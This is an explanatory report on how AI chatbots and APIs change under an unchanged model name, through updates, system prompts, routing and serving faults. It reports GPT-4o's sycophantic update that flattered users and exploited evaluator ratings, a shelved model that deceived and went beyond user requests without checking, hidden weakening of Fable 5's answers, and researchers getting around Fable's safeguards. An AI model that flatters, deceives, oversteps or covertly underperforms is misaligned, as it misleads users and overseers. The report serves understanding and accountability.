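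The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs ratings, which were also one of the new reward signals it had trained the model on. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode includes "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" in its description of sycophancy. In an A/B test, the evaluators are the users, so a flattering model can score well because of the fault the test should reveal.

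Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, won the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The rate of returning users had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

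The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had reason to make the warning sound vague, and the employees may remember it as clearer than it was. Either way, people who had talked to the model at length objected, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it, a decision the company has since called "the wrong call."

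### Three versions in six days

OpenAI's two accounts, its release notes and the Times investigation together give a fairly exact sequence of events. In the table, GG is the internal name for the March version that HH replaced.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What ChatGPT ran on |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update | GG for some users, HH for others |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release and published the note | HH |
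| Sunday, April 27 | Rewrote the system prompt late at night | HH with new instructions |
| Monday, April 28 | Began the rollback, which took about 24 hours | A mixture of HH and GG |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Published its first explanation | GG |
| Friday, May 2 | Published the fuller account | GG |

OpenAI could change the system prompt within hours because that requires no retraining. The new instructions reduced the flattery but didn't eliminate it. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit after the rollback, Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said that system prompts were too blunt to reliably steer subtle behavior such as disagreeing gracefully. Replacing the model took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

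The rollback again made GG the default for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI wrote that this version had "more balanced behavior", but it was one of the updates that Altman had just described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, three of whom died. These cases do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises. HH was the default for only about four days, so it is unlikely to account for most of them. The reporters say the flattery lasted through the spring and summer, until the switch to GPT-5 in August. Experts they consulted agreed that GPT-5 was safer.

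### What OpenAI promised

In April, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several personalities. In May, it promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and give more weight to spot checks. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to let volunteers try some new versions first, and to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

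OpenAI kept the promise about personalities. By late 2025, users could choose styles such as "candid" or "friendly", and by January 2026 they could also adjust warmth and emoji use.

OpenAI's record on announcing updates is mixed. Ten days after the fuller account, it published a note about a small change to GPT-4o's instructions for creating images, which it might previously have left out. But on June 6, 2025, it announced that it was rolling back a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. Automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI's model release notes have no entry for the deployment, so people who relied on them learned of the update only when OpenAI withdrew it. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time, partly by accident, and described the change in a release note dated February 4.

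OpenAI has disclosed limitations even less consistently. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could cause small drops in sound quality and, rarely, noises resembling advertisements or background music. But its notes on four updates to its Instant models between February and May 2026 describe better tone and clearer answers and have no section on limitations, though the May note mentions that one feature would disappear. None of the four includes a sycophancy score or any other test result, so users have no more evidence about flattery than they had in April 2025.

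### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public test of the promise to block a launch over behavior came in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It was due to appear in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

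In 2025 OpenAI had mostly tracked deception, and now deception had helped to stop a release. That is good evidence that the company kept its promise, at least for a major new model. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so outsiders don't know how many other models the company has held back, or how many it has released despite objections. Astra's faults were also different from GPT-4o's, and there is no public case of OpenAI stopping a routine update because the model had become too agreeable.

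OpenAI now also tests models earlier. The checks it described in 2025 came before public release, whereas *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from use by OpenAI's own staff. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend. On the day it confirmed the shelving, the company also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that a goal it is working toward.

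In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage, including sealed-off computers during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and protections against misuse after release. That month OpenAI also began a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Outside assessors could learn of objections like those some testers raised in 2025, which only OpenAI knew about at the time. But these measures focus on the most advanced models, and the April 2025 update was a routine refresh of a model almost a year old.

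OpenAI's numbering adds to the confusion about its models' reputations. On October 26, four weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6.1 Terra in Work and Codex. Someone who remembers only that "GPT-6.1" failed its safety tests could mistake Astra's record for Terra's.

### The value of praise

Suppose a grant writer had been showing her drafts to ChatGPT since the autumn of 2024. Over the winter, out of every 200 drafts, it praised 90 of the 100 good ones and 20 of the 100 weak ones, so a praised draft was good 82 percent of the time (90 out of 110). She learned to send off whatever it praised. After the April update, it praised 98 of the good drafts and 90 of the weak ones, so a praised draft was good only 52 percent of the time (98 out of 188), barely above the 50 percent for all her drafts. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4's "no" when asked whether a number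 was prime had become uninformative in the same way.

A user who had relied on GPT-4o for feedback on her drafts since the winter would have had little reason to suspect that it had become more flattering. The menu still listed GPT-4o, and OpenAI had promised better conversations in its release note. She could not have told from one compliment whether the chatbot gave such compliments rarely or to everyone. Her chat history would not have helped either, because the candid answers from the winter and the flattering ones from late April appear under the same model name.

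Her own satisfaction would have misled her too, since users in the A/B test liked the new version and came back more often. Public rankings can have a similar weakness. In his March post, Willison noted that the version OpenAI later restored had just reached second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A month later, Altman called its personality too sycophantic. This doesn't prove that flattery won the votes, but a high rank didn't guarantee candor.

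People noticed the April update quickly because some of them asked questions whose answers they already knew. When GPT-4o praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick, they could tell that something was wrong with the chatbot. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, argued on X that people were talking about the episode only because GPT-4o was so bad at flattery, and that future systems would be harder to catch. Even a modest change would have hurt the grant writer. If the chatbot had gone from praising 20 of her 100 weak drafts to praising 40, the share of praised drafts that were good would have fallen from 82 to 69 percent, and she would probably have kept submitting the drafts it praised.

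## Changed instructions, settings and routing around the same model

OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt, which left the model's weights unchanged. A provider can also change an existing model's behavior by shortening its thinking time, deleting parts of a conversation before the model receives them, or adding a safety filter. Facchini classifies changes like these as version drift and redirecting requests to another model as product drift.

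### How one line reaches every answer

A model generates each token based on all the text before it, so a sentence in the system prompt affects every word of an answer, whatever the subject. The provider sends the same system prompt with every conversation, so editing one line can change the behavior of the whole service.

An added instruction can affect more than the behavior it describes. If a provider tells a chatbot to keep its answers short, a recipe gets tidier, but a long calculation may come out wrong, as happened when GPT-4 stopped writing out its steps in 2023.

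Companies use the system prompt for many purposes. According to Willison, OpenAI wrote instructions with teachers to create ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through a problem rather than solving it. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were relevant. Anthropic added a paragraph to Claude Opus 5's system prompt about events after its training data ended, so that the model would not deny them.

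A model's provider may give it instructions in addition to the developer's system prompt. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right one, although his request didn't contain it. Another programmer, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appeared to be OpenAI's hidden prompt, which set the default level of detail at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate. If OpenAI changed that 3 to a 5, every application that relied on the default would give longer answers without any change to its own code.

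### Grok in May 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users on X who tag @grok. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed its prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. A user who then asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. These replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

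xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had violated its internal policies. The person responsible had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. This time it promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised stricter review and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

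Users noticed the May change quickly because the replies were unrelated to their questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, many people would probably have assumed these were Grok's usual answers.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok's published prompts changed in early July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that they included a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Another line encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

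At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated the software that supplies instructions to the Grok bot on X, and the update brought back outdated ones. Over the next 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler." According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

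xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and comparing the results. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it blamed three lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Under a friendly post, the last two would do little harm. Under a hateful one, they led Grok to continue in the same vein, since it put matching the thread ahead of answering responsibly. What a user saw therefore depended on the company the question kept, whereas in May the odd replies appeared even under questions about baseball.

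The incident also showed that xAI's published prompts were incomplete. Willison first guessed that the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness had caused the outburst, but xAI blamed the line about offending people, which had never appeared in the published history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison criticized xAI for updating the public files by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live. The stricter review that xAI had promised in May might not have caught the faulty text either, because it came in through a software update rather than an edit to the prompt.

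Willison also passed on an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a new prompt was a sufficient explanation, since other companies' models could not be pushed into racism so easily. Bicking argued that post-training limits how far an instruction can move a model, so the same line might have made another chatbot merely rude. If he is right, the July episode is evidence about Grok's weights as well as its prompt, and removing the three lines did not fix the weakness in the weights.

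Days later, xAI corrected two behaviors of its new model, Grok 4, by editing its prompt again. Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk had said on a subject when asked for its own opinion, and when asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. This time xAI published the edits on GitHub, so Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines.

### Who publishes the instructions

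xAI's public files have since gone stale. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page still offered the Grok prompts, but the company had last updated them on November 18, 2025, although it had updated several of its other projects that summer and autumn. It is unlikely that xAI changed no instructions for ten months, so the files probably no longer match what Grok receives.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025. Only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading chatbots, and xAI was still updating its files at the time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not publish theirs. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published its system prompts.

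Anthropic has published the instructions for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and promised to log changes to them. The log shows that on November 19, 2025, it added a line to the prompts of two existing models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, saying that Claude need not apologize to people who insult it and can insist on kindness. A user who found Claude firmer that week could look up the reason. But the published text leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and it does not cover the API or Claude Code, the product in which Anthropic's instructions caused the most trouble in 2026.

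### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. A developer describes a task, and a Claude model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The software around the model, called a harness, sets the text and settings the model receives at each step. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected Anthropic's office tool, Claude Cowork, and a kit for building agents, but not the API.

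The first change was to the default reasoning effort. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and made users' allowances last longer. Users soon said the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible selector, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 Anthropic restored the high default, and it later set the default for Opus 4.7 one level above high.

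Any user could have undone this change with a single command, but most did not. Most people therefore use Claude at its default setting, so a glowing review of Opus 4.6 at high effort did not describe what they were using in March.

The second change contained a bug. A model has no memory of a task beyond the text it receives, so Claude Code resends the conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning, with each request. Anthropic keeps recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a long pause, the text is no longer in the cache and the model has to process all of it again. On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this work by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. The bug made the software delete it again at every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

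Claude then had a record of which files it had edited but not why. It repeated itself, made odd tool choices and seemed forgetful. The constant deletions also made requests repeatedly miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users exhausted their allowances unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change was a new line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, tended to be wordy, so the line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the line for weeks without finding a problem. While investigating the complaints, it ran ablations on a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

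| Change | In force in 2026 | Models | Who was likely to notice | Notice to users at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default | A message in the program, with reasons |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who returned to a session after an hour or more | None that Anthropic mentions |
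| Word limits | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Potentially everyone using these models | None that Anthropic mentions |

### Why it looked like a general decline

Anthropic wrote that each change had affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. For example, one programmer who uses Claude Code every day might keep the default settings and finish each task in a single sitting, while another sets the effort to high but leaves sessions open overnight. If they had talked on April 8, the first would have said that the tool had recovered the day before, and the second that it was as bad as ever. Both would have been right, but neither could have known that they were describing different faults.

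By Anthropic's dates, the three changes overlapped less than the complaints did. The first two were both in force from March 26 to April 7, and none was in force between April 10 and April 16. A user who had trouble again on April 17 would naturally have thought the old problem had never gone away.

The faults got through Anthropic's testing for different reasons. Tests detected the drop from lower effort, but Anthropic judged it acceptable in exchange for speed. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test missed the deletion bug because it appeared only in sessions left idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in a post about Anthropic's explanation, estimated that he spent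 more time in them than in new sessions. He had 11 open as he wrote.

Anthropic's usual tests were too narrow to catch the problem with the word limits. Small losses are also hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of a set of programming tasks and a new instruction lowers that to 67. To distinguish this drop from chance with the usual confidence, a company would need about 1,900 independent attempts with each version of the prompt, or somewhat fewer if it compared results task by task. Anthropic did not publish the size of the test that showed the 3 percent drop.

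InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some programmers praised Anthropic for publishing so much detail. One programmer objected that the company had changed the prompt after publishing benchmark scores obtained with an older one, and asked it to at least tell users about such changes. A Reddit user reported that the brevity instructions were still in place after April 20. Other users could not check this against a public file, because Anthropic publishes prompts only for its chat apps.

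Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it right away. This is consistent with a model that thinks less or loses its earlier reasoning, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, to release riskier changes gradually and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. It did not promise to announce each prompt change, though it opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

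### Routing between models

OpenAI made routing part of the product with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, the router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the answer needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this."

OpenAI also keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models by hand, which answers they prefer and how often answers are correct. The same question asked in two different weeks could therefore go to different models, even if OpenAI has not changed either model.

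Routing changes can have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that the fast model answers 60 percent of hard questions correctly and the reasoning model 90 percent. If the router sends seven out of ten hard questions to the reasoning model, the system answers 81 percent correctly (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60). If the router fails and sends them all to the fast model, accuracy drops to 60 percent.

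Something like this happened on GPT-5's launch day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that the router, or "autoswitcher," had been down for part of the day and that GPT-5 had therefore seemed "way dumber." He said OpenAI was adjusting when the router chose the slower model, and promised to show more clearly which model was answering. First impressions of GPT-5 thus came partly from a broken router. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), high expectations added to the disappointment.

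The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reports that some users also suspected OpenAI of using the router to send costly requests to cheaper models. Within days, OpenAI added Auto, Fast and Thinking to the menu. On December 11, 2025, it ended automatic switching to reasoning models on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant the default. OpenAI announced the change in its release notes, where Wired spotted it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Free users who had learned in the autumn that ChatGPT would take longer on hard problems could no longer count on that. Users on more expensive plans kept automatic switching, and by March 2026 they could turn it on or off, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's note.

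Claude Code also uses a form of routing, handing some tasks to Haiku, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model. Reddit users cited by InfoQ said this happens more often than people expect and is visible only in the detailed logs.

### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing another router, for sensitive or emotional conversations. When a conversation touches on such topics, ChatGPT may switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025). The router chooses separately for each message, and the switch is temporary. Someone who has picked GPT-4o and mentions a bereavement may get one reply from another model and the next from GPT-4o.

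This routing may make the answers safer, but it also makes a model's record harder to interpret. If GPT-4o seems to handle a crisis well, another model may have written the reply. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who use the API cannot test this routing on a large scale.

Researchers compared the ChatGPT website with the API. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI offered the API models as equivalents of those in the chat, but the results differed. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, over the API as on the website. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as over the API. GPT-5 showed more harmful behavior on the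 website, but the gap was smaller.

The study can't separate the possible causes, which include the system prompt, filters and routing. It is also small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the graders agreed only moderately. Still, the GPT-4o gap is too large to ignore. Most published tests use the API, so their scores may be a poor guide to the chatbot people talk to.

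### Claude Fable 5 and its filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, which it gave only to selected partners for cyberdefense. Both products run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, so the two can give very different answers to the same security question.

Most of Fable 5's safeguards were visible. When a request looked dangerous, the user saw a notice and got an answer from a weaker model. But Anthropic made Fable's answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI models less effective without telling the user. It disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes the outcry among researchers, some of whom called the practice secret sabotage. Anthropic apologized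 within a day or so of the launch and said it would make these limits visible too.

The hidden limits could have damaged Fable's reputation as well as its users' work. A researcher who got a deliberately weakened answer could not have distinguished it from the model's best attempt, and would have concluded that Fable was bad at the subject.

On June 12, Anthropic suspended both models after the US government restricted foreigners' access to them. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it had a new safety classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and it mentions no retraining of the model. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.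 When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

How much the rerouting matters depends on a person's work. Suppose Fable 5 solves 90 percent of a certain kind of task and Opus 4.8 solves 80 percent. A web designer who triggers the classifier in 2 percent of requests would get a solution 89.8 percent of the time. A security engineer who triggers it in half of them would get one 85 percent of the time, and so would have more reason than the designer to discount a colleague's review from early June. The engineer can at least see from the notice which model produced each answer, and so need not count a mistake by Opus 4.8 against Fable 5.

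## Faults and differences in how a model is run

Anthropic chose the changes that weakened Claude Code in 2026, even if it misjudged their effects. A model's answers can also change when its maker has left the weights, instructions and settings alone. In April 2024, after users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that he saw nowhere such drift could happen, because every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran exactly the same software (reproduced in Willison 2024). Sixteen months later, some of Anthropic's servers gave customers worse answers for weeks because of how the company ran its models.

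The same weights can produce different answers for several reasons. One is numerical precision, the number of bits (binary digits) a computer uses to store a number. Sixteen bits allow about 65,000 different values and eight bits only 256, so an eight-bit copy of a model is cheaper to run but less precise. Chips from different makers also do the same arithmetic differently. A compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a particular chip, may rearrange the arithmetic to speed it up. Load balancing spreads requests over many machines, so it helps determine which of these variations a user gets.

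In experiments for *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a model's output changed with the number of graphics chips (GPUs), their hardware version and the batch size. The prompt and random seed stayed the same, and the software always chose the most likely token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces the effect of batch size to the software, which may switch to a different calculation routine when a batch grows or shrinks, even if nobody has made a mistake.

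### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In 2025 it ran the models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced that summer's complaints to three faults, which overlapped in late August.

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | What went wrong |
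|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, with the last repairs on September 18 | Sonnet 4 | Some answers got worse |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to 28 for the Opus models, to September 2 for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler fault | From August 25 or 26 to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The software sometimes lost the likeliest tokens |

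In the first fault, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. The fault began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8 percent of all Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent many more requests to these servers, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. Anthropic did not explain why these servers gave worse answers to shorter requests.

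A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the corrupted output. A feature meant to speed up the calculation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The compiler fault went back further, to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, when it should always pick that token. The model calculated its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster, so the steps sometimes ranked different tokens first.

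A simplified example shows how software can lose its best candidate this way. Suppose the top word scores 12.02. One step works in 32 bits and sets the cutoff at 12.02. The next step keeps every word that reaches the cutoff, but it reads the scores in the 16-bit format, which rounds 12.02 to 12.00. The top word now falls below the cutoff, so the software discards it.

Anthropic added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, thinking the rewrite had fixed the cause. This exposed another bug, which the workaround had hidden for eight months. The bug was in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. Any errors from the shortcut should have been limited to very unlikely tokens, but with certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results.

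The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which calculations ran before it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly less efficient one. It warned developers that the fix could also slightly change which unlikely tokens the model considers.

### Why some users had trouble repeatedly

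Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered someone, it would probably answer their follow-up messages too. Suppose 100 people each sent 20 messages during the worst hour. If each message had had a separate 16 percent chance of going to a wrong server, about 97 people would have had at least one message misrouted, with an average of about three per person. If every conversation had stayed on the server where it began, 16 people would have had all 20 messages misrouted and the other 84 would have had none. The real pattern was somewhere between these two.

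About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

The effect of the faults also depended on how customers reached Claude. According to Anthropic, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent, or four requests in a million, on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either platform. Users could not have looked up which server had answered them. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers in 2026 and found that none disclosed a request's route in its API responses.

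### Why detection took weeks

The early complaints looked like the ones Anthropic always gets. Its usual tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The decline was also hard to detect because few requests were misrouted. Even if the wrong servers had failed every task, the score on a test of the whole Sonnet 4 service would at first have dropped by less than one percentage point.

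Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

Anthropic explained the first two bugs on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 9, five weeks after the routing fault began. It credited users' detailed reports with helping it find them, and later promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of ordinary automated tests for the faulty code and objected that Anthropic's main remedy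 was to run more evaluations of the model.

By late August, some users suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude or secretly replacing the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic replied, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

The faults are consistent with this denial. Stray Thai characters save no computing power, and the compiler fault followed a change meant to make the choice of tokens more accurate. But outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's servers, so they must take the general statement on trust. The statement also does not rule out other trade-offs. In March 2026, Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly weaker answers in Claude Code in exchange for shorter waits, though it told users about the change.

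### One open model, many hosts

Such differences can also last for months when nothing is broken. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so any company with enough chips can host the model and sell access to it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 hosts in a sample from late 2025, and 23 of them offered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. Hosts of the same model differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors. The researchers work for a company whose service chooses between hosts, and they did not compare the quality of the answers.

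*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 endpoints, each of them one company's version of one model. The Stanford researchers ran the tests in the summer of 2024. Nine companies hosted the endpoints, and the models were the smaller and larger versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The researchers had every endpoint continue 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, about ten times per snippet. They also gave the smaller models 20 programming problems and 20 general requests.

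A statistical test compared answers from 31 endpoints with answers sampled in the same way from Meta's published weights, run once at 32 bits and once at 16, which the industry accepts as normal. The test flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both sets. It flagged 11 endpoints, of which Perplexity hosted four, Amazon Bedrock three, Groq two, and Fireworks and Replicate one each.

A flag means that the answers differed, but they may not be worse. In one example, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B continued a passage about a book three times and gave the same publisher and year each time, while Meta's weights gave more varied continuations. By the researchers' measure, Perplexity's version was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. On the programming problems, differences between versions correlated moderately with gaps in accuracy.

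The test could not identify the cause of a failure, which might have been lower precision, a hidden watermark in the text or a badly implemented setting. Passing did not prove that the weights were identical, because the test missed some altered models in trials where the researchers knew which ones had been altered. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and adds that none of the hosts saw the results before publication.

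### Precision on the label

Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that only two of the nine hosts told customers about techniques that could alter the answers. Together mentioned quantization, and Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers for similar requests. Perplexity disclosed nothing about precision. Its version of Llama 3 8B failed every test, while Together's passed every one, but nobody outside Perplexity knows whether precision was the reason.

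Two years later, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) still treats this audit as the central evidence that hosts deviate from the published weights. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) examined a different model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, on 19 endpoints. Thirteen ran it at 16 bits. The other six, which the paper grouped as eight-bit versions, scored on average 5.5 points lower on a set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Short general-knowledge tests showed no such gap, so a customer who tried a few factual questions would probably not have noticed a difference.

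The size of the gap is uncertain. The paper gives the largest difference between two endpoints on AIME as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. The 2025 competition also had only 30 problems, so a 9-point difference is fewer than three problems.

Parasail included "FP8", an eight-bit number format, in the label of its eight-bit version, while Nebius called its version "Fast". Gao, Wang and Yu count both labels as honest disclosure, but a customer would have to know already that "Fast" can mean fewer bits. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts in 2026 and found that their main shortcoming was still incomplete disclosure of quantization and of changes to the underlying model.

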